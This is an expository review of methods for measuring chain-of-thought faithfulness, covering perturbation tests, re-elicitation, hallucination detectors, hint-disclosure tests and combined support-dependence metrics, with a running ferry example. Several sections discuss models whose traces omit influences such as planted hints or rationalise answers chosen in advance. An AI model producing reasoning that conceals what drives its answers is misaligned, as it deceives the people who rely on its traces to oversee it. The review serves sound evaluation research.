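Some evaluations test only the traces that led to correct answers. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how this can bias the result. They generated arithmetic problems in which each value depends on earlier ones, and made three versions of each:

- the original problem
- a version with one intermediate value changed, so that the answer usually changes too
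- a placebo version with a harmless edit that leaves the answer the same

In the ferry problem, a placebo edit might change "the drive takes 40 minutes" to "it takes 40 minutes to drive there".

The table shows the results for GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems.

| Original answer | Correct after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Share correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 299 | 216 | 58.1% |
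| Wrong | 208 | 277 | 42.9% |
| All problems | 507 | 493 | 50.7% |

An evaluator who kept only the problems that GLM-5.3 had originally solved would report 58.1 percent instead of 50.7 percent. Let C be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be the same for the answer after the edit. The difference is

Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance measures how much more often the two kinds of success occur together than they would by chance. Both answers were correct in 29.9% of cases, so the covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515, or about 0.038. Dividing by 0.515 gives 0.074, the 7.4-point difference.

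GLM-5.3 was more likely to solve both the original and edited versions of problems with fewer operations. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8 percent of the gap, and the rest remains unexplained. The other three models that made errors had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, but only the 6.0-point gap was statistically significant on its own. When a program can calculate the correct answer after an edit, the evaluator can solve this problem simply by including every trace.

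Accuracy can therefore raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another. A model that can solve the problem without its trace scores low when the test counts any change in the answer, while being good at solving problems raises its score when the test requires the correct new answer.

Pan and Pan gave the model each edited problem as a new task instead of editing a trace it had written. Their results show how well the model solved changed problems, but not whether its original answer depended on its reasoning. The bias formula still applies to any test that each trace either passes or fails.

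They also used the placebo edits only to check the problems, and did not report how often those edits changed each model's answer. That rate would be useful for comparison. If answers changed in 30 percent of cases after a new driving time but in 10 percent after harmless rewording, only about 20 percentage points would reflect the new information.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Even a well-designed edit tests only one part of the link between a trace and an answer. Besides sufficiency and necessity, Jia and colleagues define completeness. A trace C is complete if the prompt P provides almost no further information about the answer A once the trace is known:

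I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

Suppose the ferry question also mentions that a friend expects Ana to catch the ferry. The friend's opinion makes the model more likely to answer "catches", but the trace is incomplete because it discusses only the times. Editing the driving time could still change the answer, so a test of necessity might not detect the omission.

Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by giving the trace to a separate model and calculating how uncertain that model is about the answer. They use two methods to measure the other two properties. One blocks the answer's direct connections to either the trace or the prompt, then uses the KL divergence to measure how far the answer's probabilities move. If "misses" has a probability of 0.95 normally and 0.90 without access to the trace, the divergence is about 0.02. If the probability instead falls to 0.50, the divergence is about 0.49, which suggests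 that the trace matters much more.

The other method leaves everything in place and calculates how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the model's internal representation of each piece of text. It then finds what share of that sensitivity comes from the trace. A long trace may have a larger share simply because it has more pieces.

Jia and colleagues checked these measures by comparing two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 percent of its traces, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did so in 54.3 percent. As expected, the measures based on uncertainty and sensitivity ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the measure that blocked the trace reversed the order. With only two models, a useless measure would have an even chance of ranking them correctly, so this is weak evidence for the measures that succeeded.

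### Asking for the answer again

Another approach, called re-elicitation, leaves the reasoning unchanged and removes only the answer. In *TrAC*, the evaluator adds an end-of-reasoning marker and the words "The final answer is" to the finished reasoning, and the same model completes the sentence. Across the experiments, the new answer matched the original for 87.6 percent of correct traces but only 24.7 percent of incorrect ones.

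Re-elicitation lies between a test of support and a test of dependence. Like a test of support, it is used to find which answer the reasoning leads to, as Ovalle and colleagues did with a separate reader. In re-elicitation, the model that wrote the trace is the one reading it, so the result also reflects how that model turns its reasoning into an answer. Re-elicitation does not establish dependence, because the evaluator has not changed the reasoning and the model may answer from the question, which is still in its context.

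*TrAC* reports how well re-elicitation separated correct from incorrect answers, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.834 with the model's own trace, 0.681 with shuffled traces and 0.734 with the question alone. The question alone therefore gave about 70 percent of the improvement over chance that the model's own trace gave.

These figures also measure whether the answer is correct, not whether the trace supports it. A model that adds 40 minutes to 8:30, wrongly gets 8:50 and answers "catches" may well give the same answer again. Agreement between the answers shows that the answer is stable, even if the step that led to it is wrong.

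Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, apply a similar idea to faulty reasoning by simulated math students. They hide the student's wrong answer, tell a model to follow the student's logic without correcting it, and check which answer the model reaches. Forward consistency is their term for the share of answers that match the student's. The prompted models in the table received five examples first.

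| Model | Student's wrong answer | Correct answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.7% | 70.7% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% | 38.7% | 9.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 61.7% | 22.3% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned for the task | 70.2% | 4.6% | 25.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 usually corrected the student's mistake, despite the instruction. An evaluator who relied on the model would often conclude that the student's reasoning did not lead to the student's answer, when in fact the model had not followed that reasoning. The much smaller Llama model followed the mistakes more often, but it could also have learned in training which wrong answers students tend to give.

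A reader can also recover an answer from a trace that doesn't justify it. In one example from Ikram and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 had to write reasoning for a wrong answer of 4 to a problem about plastic spoons. It correctly found that the package had contained 10 spoons, then subtracted 6 for no good reason. If the evaluator hides the 4, a reader can still work it out from "10 − 6". Ikram and colleagues therefore use a language model to reject traces that force the wrong answer in this way.

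### Following bad reasoning and ignoring good reasoning

Good reasoning can have no effect on a model's answer if the model can already answer without it. Swaroop and colleagues give an example in which the question describes happy hardcore, an energetic kind of dance music, and asks whether it would be unusual at a funeral. The reasoning in the trace is that the music is upbeat and funerals are sombre, so it would be unusual. That supports the answer, "True", but replacing any of the four steps produced a score of 0.000. The question had already supplied nearly all the same facts, so the model could answer without the trace. In the two-by-two table of support and dependence, this answer is supported by its reasoning but does not depend on it.

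Making a model follow its reasoning more closely does not always improve it. LIFT is mainly a method for training models to let their reasoning steps influence their answers. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on GSM8K after this training, with and without an added reward for correct answers.

| Training | Average score after replacing a step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.58 | 90% |
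| Dependence and correct answers | 1.33 | 87% |
| Dependence only | 3.14 | 39% |

Training only for dependence produced by far the strongest link between the steps and the answer, but the model then got most of the problems wrong. A model can score well on dependence by letting every irrelevant fact in its trace affect its answer, even though it then does badly on arithmetic.

A model can also be right to ignore an edit to its reasoning. If the question says that the drive takes 40 minutes and the edited reasoning says 20, a careful reasoner should trust the question and still answer "misses", but the usual score would count this as a lack of dependence on the reasoning. Somov and colleagues tried telling models that someone might have changed the reasoning and that it should take priority over the original question. With the strongest version of this instruction, the share of Qwen3-8B's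 answers that followed its reasoning both before and after an edit rose from 52 to 63 percent in chemistry but fell from 31 to 21 percent in fact-checking. Conflict with the question therefore explains at most some of the failures, and clearer instructions do not reliably prevent them.

Editing one step at a time can miss an answer's dependence on the reasoning when two separate steps each lead to that answer. The ferry trace might calculate that Ana arrives at 9:10 and also that she would have had to leave by 8:20. If the evaluator changes either calculation, the other still leads to the answer "misses", so each step seems unnecessary. Changing both might reverse the answer. Long traces often include checks like this, and Swaroop and colleagues suggest editing several steps together as future work.

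### Unnatural edits and cost

An edit can change the answer simply because the new text is strange. Swaroop and colleagues found that traces with scores above 8 were typically incoherent, and excluded them from LIFT's training data. A score of 8 means the original answer has become about 3,000 times less likely, but gibberish can have this effect even if the replaced step was unimportant. Such traces could also distort an average, since nine scores of 0 and one of 10 have a mean of 1, close to Mistral-7B's result on GSM8K.

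Other edits change too little. Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80 percent of their inserted mistakes were plausible, so up to a fifth may not have been real mistakes. If the new sentence is true, the answer should stay the same even when it depends on the reasoning, and the test will underestimate that dependence. The rows of dots are also a poor imitation of reasoning. Accuracy fell slightly on some tasks when the rows were long, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text. A model might still use extra computation when the text is more familiar.

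Truncation avoids invented text, but it forces the model to answer before it has finished reasoning. Blocking the model's internal connections is even further from normal use. In all these cases, a comparison with a harmless edit of the same kind would help, because it shows how much the disturbance alone changes the answer.

Interventions also need far more computation than comparing two embeddings. LIFT generates a new continuation for each step it tests. Testing every step of a trace with 50 equally long steps means generating the equivalent of about 25 complete traces, if each continuation is as long as the text it replaces. Scoring 300 to 480 questions took Swaroop and colleagues four to five hours per model and dataset, even though the models had at most 8 billion parameters. Re-elicitation needs much less computation because it generates only a short answer. In *TrAC*, it added 2 percent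 to the response time when the system could reuse its stored processing of the trace, and 16 percent when it could not.

A similarity score or an entailment test needs only a transcript, but an intervention also requires the same model, the original prompt and a way to insert edited reasoning before the answer. Somov and colleagues used only open models because most closed ones don't allow such insertions.

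## Which measure catches unsupported answers when several are tested together?

LLM judges did best in two of the broadest comparisons, one that checked answers against documents and one that checked reasoning traces, but they missed many faults. The ranking of the other methods depends heavily on how researchers created the errors and what the labels mean.

### Answers checked against documents

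Many systems search for documents and then have a language model answer from them. Checking such an answer is much like checking a reasoning trace, with the document as the premise. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested several detectors on this task. Sinha used answers already known to be unsupported to set each detector's threshold, so that it would flag about 95 percent of them. What matters then is how many sound answers it also flags. The main detector gave equal weight to three scores:

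- one minus the highest cosine similarity between the answer and any document
- one minus an NLI model's entailment probability for the answer's least supported sentence
- the share of the answer's words that have no close match in the documents

Sinha created wrong answers for the Natural Questions dataset by swapping in answers to other questions. The detector caught 95.8 percent of them and flagged no sound answers. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers, it caught 94.5 percent but also flagged every sound answer. ROSCOE's similarity scores likewise detected steps from another solution far more easily than gaps in an argument.

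The table shows how other methods did on HaluEval.

| Method | Unsupported answers caught | Sound answers wrongly flagged (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, BGE embeddings | 94.3% | 100% (99–100%) |
| Cosine similarity, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% (96–100%) |
| Cross-encoder trained to rank search results | 94.9% | 99% (95–100%) |
| One NLI model | 94.2% | 100% |
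| Two NLI models combined | 93.2% | 57% (46–68%) |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 67.0% | 7% (3–14%) |

The judge's 7 percent false-alarm rate is not directly comparable with the other rates, because a detector that flags fewer answers makes fewer false alarms. Sinha therefore estimated that if the main detector's threshold were raised until it caught 67 percent of unsupported answers, as the judge did, it would still flag about 78 percent of sound ones. Flagging 67 percent of all answers at random would be better, because it would flag only about 67 percent of the sound ones.

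At the original threshold, the detector accepted about 5 percent of the unsupported answers and none of the sound ones. Sound answers scored slightly better on average (0.302 against 0.332, where lower is better), but the scores in each group had a standard deviation of more than 0.1, and the answers with the best scores were all unsupported. Length may be one reason, because a short correct answer can resemble a long document less than a wrong answer that repeats several of the document's phrases.

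The matched comparison is strong evidence against the main detector, but it leaves out the two combined NLI models, the closest alternative to the judge. They caught 93.2 percent of unsupported answers with 57 percent false positives, and might have come much closer to the judge at a stricter threshold. The judge gave only a one-word verdict, so Sinha had no threshold to adjust. An evaluator who needs to catch 95 percent of unsupported answers therefore can't make the judge more sensitive by adjusting a threshold.

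Sinha classes NLI as another form of semantic similarity and concludes that only reasoning solves the task. This classification obscures the fact that the combined NLI models did much better than any embedding model. The prompt asked the judge only for "faithful" or "hallucination", so the judge wrote no reasoning before its verdict. Its success shows that a language model can often tell faithful answers from hallucinated ones, but not that written reasoning is responsible.

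Sinha worked alone and used small samples. The judge's false positive rate is based on about 100 sound answers, and an appendix lists it as 11 percent instead of 7. Sinha also argues that detection becomes harder as language models improve, citing the embeddings' lower false positive rate of 50 percent on biographies written by the older GPT-3. But only about 19 of those 238 biographies were accurate, so that rate is very uncertain. In a third set of answers, the embeddings' false positive rates were nearly the same for OpenAI's models (89 percent), Mistral (88 percent) and Llama-2 (86 percent).

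### Small changes in legal answers

Swapped answers make detectors look better than they are, so a more realistic test makes smaller changes to the answers. In *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024) started with GPT-4's answers to legal questions, which legal professionals had checked against the source texts. They had GPT-4o alter some sentences slightly. In one original answer, the duty to preserve documents can end when a party no longer expects litigation. In the altered version, it ends when the party files a motion to dismiss, which only asks a court to end the case.

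The test set had 316 answers, and the methods included similarity scores, NLI models and LLM judges. The best method reached a macro-F1 of 0.8, so it still made a substantial number of mistakes. Answers in the full collection average about five sentences, and most sentences in an altered answer are unchanged, so a detector that averages over sentences can miss the alteration.

Comparing an answer with each source sentence separately can miss contradictions. One of the NLI methods scores an answer sentence by its lowest probability of contradiction with any source sentence. Suppose the source contains two sentences, "The ferry leaves at 9:00" and "The dock has a café." The answer "The ferry leaves at 10:00" contradicts the first but not the second, so its score is close to zero and it passes. Using the highest probability would catch this error but would raise more false alarms in a long document.

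Trautmann and colleagues also trained a cross-encoder on 558 examples, and their training labels show how poorly similarity detects these changes. They labelled each original sentence with its cosine similarity to the closest source sentence, typically between 0.8 and 0.99. For the altered sentence, they used the same source sentence and subtracted the similarity from 1, so an original labelled 0.9 had an altered partner labelled 0.1. The difference between the labels came from knowing which sentence GPT-4o had changed, not from the embeddings. On the development examples, the larger model reached a macro-F1 of 0.73. The smaller one reached 0.45, with an accuracy of 49 percent, about the same as guessing.

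### Reasoning traces with expert labels

*FaithCoT-Bench* compares judges and interventions on reasoning traces. Shen and colleagues tested how well nine methods and two simple baselines identified the traces that two experts had labelled unfaithful. The table gives F1, averaged here over four sets of questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. The open models are Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the closed ones are GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

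| Method | Traces from open models | Traces from closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the whole trace | 72 | 52 |
| Judge that checks each step | 64 | 45 |
| Inserting mistakes | 52 | 38 |
| Following the answer's probability through the trace | 47 | Not tested |
| Forcing an early answer | 45 | 37 |
| Paraphrasing the trace | 39 | 40 |
| Shuffling the answer options | 38 | 30 |
| Measuring the information gained from the trace | 38 | Not tested |
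| Removing steps | 37 | 35 |
| Measuring the fluency of the text | 37 | Not tested |
| Guessing at random | 40 | 25 |

The judges clearly agreed best with the experts. Shen and colleagues conclude that the two methods based on the model's internal probabilities did worst, but this is less clear because on the open models, where every method ran, those two averaged an F1 of 42, the same as the five interventions. Few of these scores are impressive. The experts labelled about a third of all traces unfaithful, so a method that flagged every trace would have an F1 of about 50.

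Inserting mistakes worked best for algebra, with an F1 of 67 for Llama's traces and 59 for Qwen's. In algebra, later steps usually depend on earlier results, so a mistake is likely to spread to the answer if the model is following its trace. A trace about common misconceptions often contains several loosely connected facts, and changing one may not change the answer even if the model used the others.

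The labels also favour the judges. The experts relied only on visible signs, and the whole-trace judge's prompt describes the same two kinds of unfaithfulness that the experts were guided by. If a model wrote a convincing trace after settling on its answer, an intervention could detect this even though both the judge and the experts missed it.

Some labels are questionable even as descriptions of the text. One question was what "coma" originally stood for. The trace derives the word from the Greek for deep sleep and reaches the correct answer, that it did not originally stand for anything. The experts labelled the trace unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation. But the Greek origin is a good reason to reject the idea that the word began as an abbreviation, so the trace seems to support its answer.

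An evaluator interested in support might also prefer the other judge, which penalises every faulty step, because such steps can leave an answer unsupported. That judge disagrees with the experts more often because they counted a trace as faithful if it appeared to show the model's real reasoning, including any mistakes. Shen and colleagues did not test embeddings or NLI models, so their ranking does not show where these would fall.

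### Does a detector read the reasoning or only the answer?

A more promising use of embeddings is to look for wrong answers by comparing several responses to the same question, as Xu and colleagues did with an NLI model. But such a detector might succeed just by measuring whether the final answers agree, without using the reasoning.

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, propose two checks for this. Both leave the reasoning as it was:

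- FORCE replaces the final answer in every response with the correct one, in a standard format.
- REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the final answer.

Suppose a reasoning trace about catching a ferry wrongly adds 40 minutes to 8:30, gets 8:50 and answers "catches". FORCE changes the answer to "misses", and REMOVE deletes it. Both versions keep the faulty addition and the original label of "incorrect", so a detector that uses the reasoning should still be able to separate this trace from a correct one.

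Zollicoffer and colleagues gave each detector ten responses per question and measured AUROC for detecting incorrect answers, where 0.5 is chance. The table shows their results averaged over five models. The other subjects are tracking objects through a series of swaps, graduate-level science, and causal reasoning about the environment. RACE combines several signals, including how much the responses agree with each other and how well the reasoning fits the answer.

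| Detector | Mathematics, FORCE | Mathematics, REMOVE | Other subjects, FORCE | Other subjects, REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between responses | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Uncertainty estimated from embeddings | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| NLI, lack of contradiction | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RACE | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| TRACT | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

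In mathematics, cosine similarity worked fairly well even without the original answers, so the scores reflected something in the reasoning. Correct solutions to a problem probably share more intermediate results than incorrect ones do. The mathematics result is good evidence that embeddings can help when an evaluator has several responses. In the other subjects, both cosine similarity and NLI performed close to chance.

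RACE was less stable. On traces that Gemma 3 27B wrote for the science questions, RACE's AUROC was 0.59 after REMOVE but 0.24 after FORCE, so it usually rated incorrect traces above correct ones once all the answers were right. This is especially bad for detecting support, because a faulty trace often no longer leads to its answer after FORCE makes that answer correct. A detector that properly compared the trace with the answer would have an easier task after FORCE.

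TRACT, Zollicoffer and colleagues' own detector, uses neither embeddings nor an NLI model. It counts features such as questions, hedging words and irregular step lengths, and measures how many words the ten responses share. It ignores the steps that announce the answer, so its scores should barely change under either check, and passing them is mostly a result of its design. The more informative finding is that it detected incorrect answers better than the other methods on average.

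The checks have limits, which Zollicoffer and colleagues partly acknowledge. They can reveal that a detector relies on the answer, but a detector that passes may still not assess the logic. TRACT doesn't check any reasoning step, and a detector that gave random scores would also be stable. The labels record whether the original answer was correct, so an invalid trace that reaches the right answer by luck counts as correct. Relying on answers isn't always a fault. On unaltered responses, combining TRACT with the best of the other detectors raised its average AUROC by 0.05 to 0.20, and a simple count of matching answers was one of the most consistently useful additions.

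### Do tests of dependence agree with one another?

A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B but its trace doesn't mention the hint, the trace fails. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) ran this test on three small open models. The hints were the professor's opinion and two less obvious ones, one in the prompt's metadata and one that marked the suggested answer with black squares. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80 percent of the traces failed in every setting.

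They then gave the failed traces two other tests. One replaced the trace with an ellipsis and passed it if the answer changed. In many settings, more than 20 percent passed, with a maximum of 60 percent. For two larger models, the maximum was 72 percent. The other test adjusted the model's weights to make it unlearn one step of the trace at a time, then had it answer without a trace. A trace passed if unlearning any one step changed the answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, on every task and with every hint, at least half of the traces this test could assess passed.

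Both sides could be right, because the tests measure different things. The hint test checks whether the trace discloses a known influence, while replacing the trace checks whether the answer depends on the trace. In Jia and colleagues' terms, a trace can be necessary without being complete.

The unlearning test is also lenient, because a trace passes if unlearning any one step changes the answer. Suppose each step has a 7 percent chance of changing the answer by accident when it is unlearned. If those chances are independent, a trace with ten steps would pass by accident about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 0.52). The high pass rates are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

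Zaman and Srivastava go further and separate the hint's effect through the trace from its direct effect. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, and c and c_h the traces that the model writes for each. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the model gives "catches" a probability of 0.10 with no hint and its ordinary trace. If we keep that trace but add a friend's opinion that Ana will catch the ferry, the probability rises to 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.15. If we instead leave out the opinion but use the trace the model wrote after seeing it, the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.40, so the indirect effect is 0.30.

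With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every task, even though the traces did not mention the hint. With the metadata hint, however, the traces from the larger Qwen3 32B made the hinted answer less likely. So traces that don't mention a hint can still influence the answer. But the model may have chosen the hinted answer first and then written an argument for it. Even without the hint, that argument could lead the same model to the hinted answer, particularly if it ended by stating that answer.

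For Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor's hint was close to 90 percent. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that many traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. However, if each trace had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the result would be about the same (1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 percent). A user normally sees one trace, and at that rate most traces would leave the hint out.

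The disclosure rates are also uncertain because the language model used to detect mentions of the hint was inaccurate. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their two other tests on only the traces that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

### Testing the metrics on edited models

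When metrics disagree, an evaluator needs cases where the right verdict is known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by editing what models had learned. For example, they taught one version of a model that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first version and an unfaithful one for the second.

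A good metric should give the faithful explanation a higher score than the unfaithful one. The table shows how often each metric did so, over four tasks and two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. Random scores would be right half the time. CC-SHAP compares the parts of the prompt that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation.

| Metric | Average | Range over tasks and models |
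|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.32–0.94 |
| Paraphrasing the trace | 0.55 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Inserting mistakes | 0.51 | 0.41–0.60 |
| Replacing the trace with filler | 0.49 | 0.27–0.82 |
| Forcing an early answer | 0.46 | 0.29–0.75 |

None of these averages is far from chance. On the hardest task, which required several facts, no metric was significantly better than chance. Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric, although it was right only slightly more often than chance. Some scores also varied greatly between models. On fact-checking, the metric that replaces the trace with filler was right 82 percent of the time for one model and 28 percent for the other.

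The result is worrying for anyone who uses an intervention to judge a single trace, but the test depends on whether the models adopted the new facts. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava stated those facts in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. They checked the edits by measuring whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to the model. On analogies between countries and cities, it was more predictable less than half the time. CC-SHAP's highest and lowest results both come from that task, so neither is reliable.

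Metrics with graded scores also did much better than those with a yes-or-no result. On fact-checking, forcing an early answer was right 75 percent of the time when the metric measured the change in the answer's probability, but only 3 percent of the time when it recorded whether the answer changed. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rule, which counts every tie as a failure, because a yes-or-no metric often gives both explanations the same result. The 3 percent therefore means that the metric rarely distinguished the explanations, not that it nearly always preferred the wrong one. Graded scores, including LIFT's, still have the advantage of registering smaller changes.

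### Measures that combine support and dependence

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, require a model to pass a test on the text and a test of cause. They first record the model's ordinary response. Then they insert a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of its reasoning and let it continue. The model passes if it meets three conditions:

- In the ordinary response, the reasoning and the answer favour the same conclusion, or the model explains why it changed its mind.
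- The same is true of the new response, including the inserted argument.
- The conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer differs from the ordinary response.

The first two conditions are what they call stance consistency, and the third is causal influence. Suppose the model ordinarily concludes that Ana misses the ferry, and the inserted text argues that 8:30 plus 40 minutes is 8:50, so she catches it. The definitions lead to these results:

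| What the model does next | Consistent? | Influenced? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 8:50 and answers "catches" | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Reasons that she catches the ferry but answers "misses" | No | Yes | Fail |
| Reasons that she misses it, without mentioning the error, and answers "misses" | No | No | Fail |
| Points out that the sum is 9:10 and answers "misses" | Yes | No | Fail |

The last case is a problem for this measure, as it is for simpler edits. The model has reasoned well but still scores low, so a low score can mean that a model is hard to mislead.

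Han and colleagues tested 12 open models on 7,186 problems and found that 49.7 percent of the cases they could assess failed. Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion, so explicit corrections cannot explain most of them. Models often returned silently to their original conclusion, especially in code and mathematics. The pass rate was 24 percent in code, 28 percent in mathematics and 70 percent in legal decisions. Larger models did not reliably do better. The pass rate rose from 42 to 73 percent between Qwen3 8B and 32B, but fell from 32 to 28 percent between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

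In two families of models, the pass rate was lower after training that rewarded correct answers than after the earlier training on example responses. It fell from 60 to 46 percent for MiMo-7B and from 61 to 51 percent for Olmo 3 7B. Han and colleagues suggest that these rewards encourage correct answers without encouraging coherent reasoning. The drop may also reflect the flaw in the measure, because a model trained to get answers right may be better at recovering from a false start. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing the share of failures in which the model openly corrected the inserted argument.

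Stance consistency is also weaker than support, because it only requires the reasoning and the answer to reach the same conclusion. The reasoning can still be bad. For example, "8:30 is before 9:00, so Ana catches the ferry" is consistent with the answer "catches". The language model that identified each part's conclusion agreed well with human annotators (an F1 of 0.95), but the measure doesn't require it to check whether that conclusion follows from the reasoning.

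Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, bring support in more directly by comparing the steps that a conclusion needs with the steps that the model relies on. For each step, they find a minimal set of earlier steps from which, together with the question, it follows. They do the same for the final answer. They then measure reliance with mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an answer Y, a question q, a needed set S and the remaining steps R, the total divides into two parts:

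I(Y; S, R | q) = I(Y; S | q) + I(Y; R | q, S)

The first part is reliance on the steps that support the answer. The second is any further reliance on the other steps, which Liu and colleagues count as unfaithful. In a ferry trace, S might be the step that gives Ana's arrival at the dock as 9:10, while R includes a remark that she is usually punctual. Suppose the arrival time reduces uncertainty about the answer by 0.6 bits and the other steps reduce it by a further 0.2. Then 0.2 of the 0.8 bits, or 25 percent, is unfaithful. The full measure adds up these amounts for every step as well as the answer.

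They also separate steps that lead to the answer from steps that do not. If the trace also calculates when Ana would arrive by bus, but the answer never uses the result, the information that goes into that calculation counts as inefficient. Inefficiency differs from length because a short trace can still include a detour that relies heavily on earlier steps.

In controlled tests, the measures responded as intended when Liu and colleagues introduced hidden dependence or detours. On mathematics and questions that combine several facts, models were consistently less certain of answers with a larger unfaithful share. Neither unfaithfulness nor inefficiency was consistently related to whether the answer was correct. Fine-tuning based on the same ideas reduced both without lowering accuracy, but calculating the measures takes a lot of computing power.

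Of these methods, this one matches support and dependence most closely, but it still has difficulties with both. A person or model still has to decide which earlier steps justify a later one, and NLI models and judges often get this wrong. There may also be more than one correct choice. If a trace shows both that Ana arrives at 9:10 and that she would have had to leave by 8:20, either result is enough to support "misses". The definition selects one minimal set, so an answer that relies on the other result can count as unfaithful even though that result is a good reason for it.

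The measure of reliance can also fail to detect unsupported answers. Every term is conditioned on the question, so the total can't exceed the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the question. If a model always answers "misses", the steps have no uncertainty to reduce, and the measure can't show whether the model calculated the arrival time or took the answer straight from the question. The measure also wouldn't detect reliance on a friend's opinion in the question, because that opinion isn't a step of the trace.
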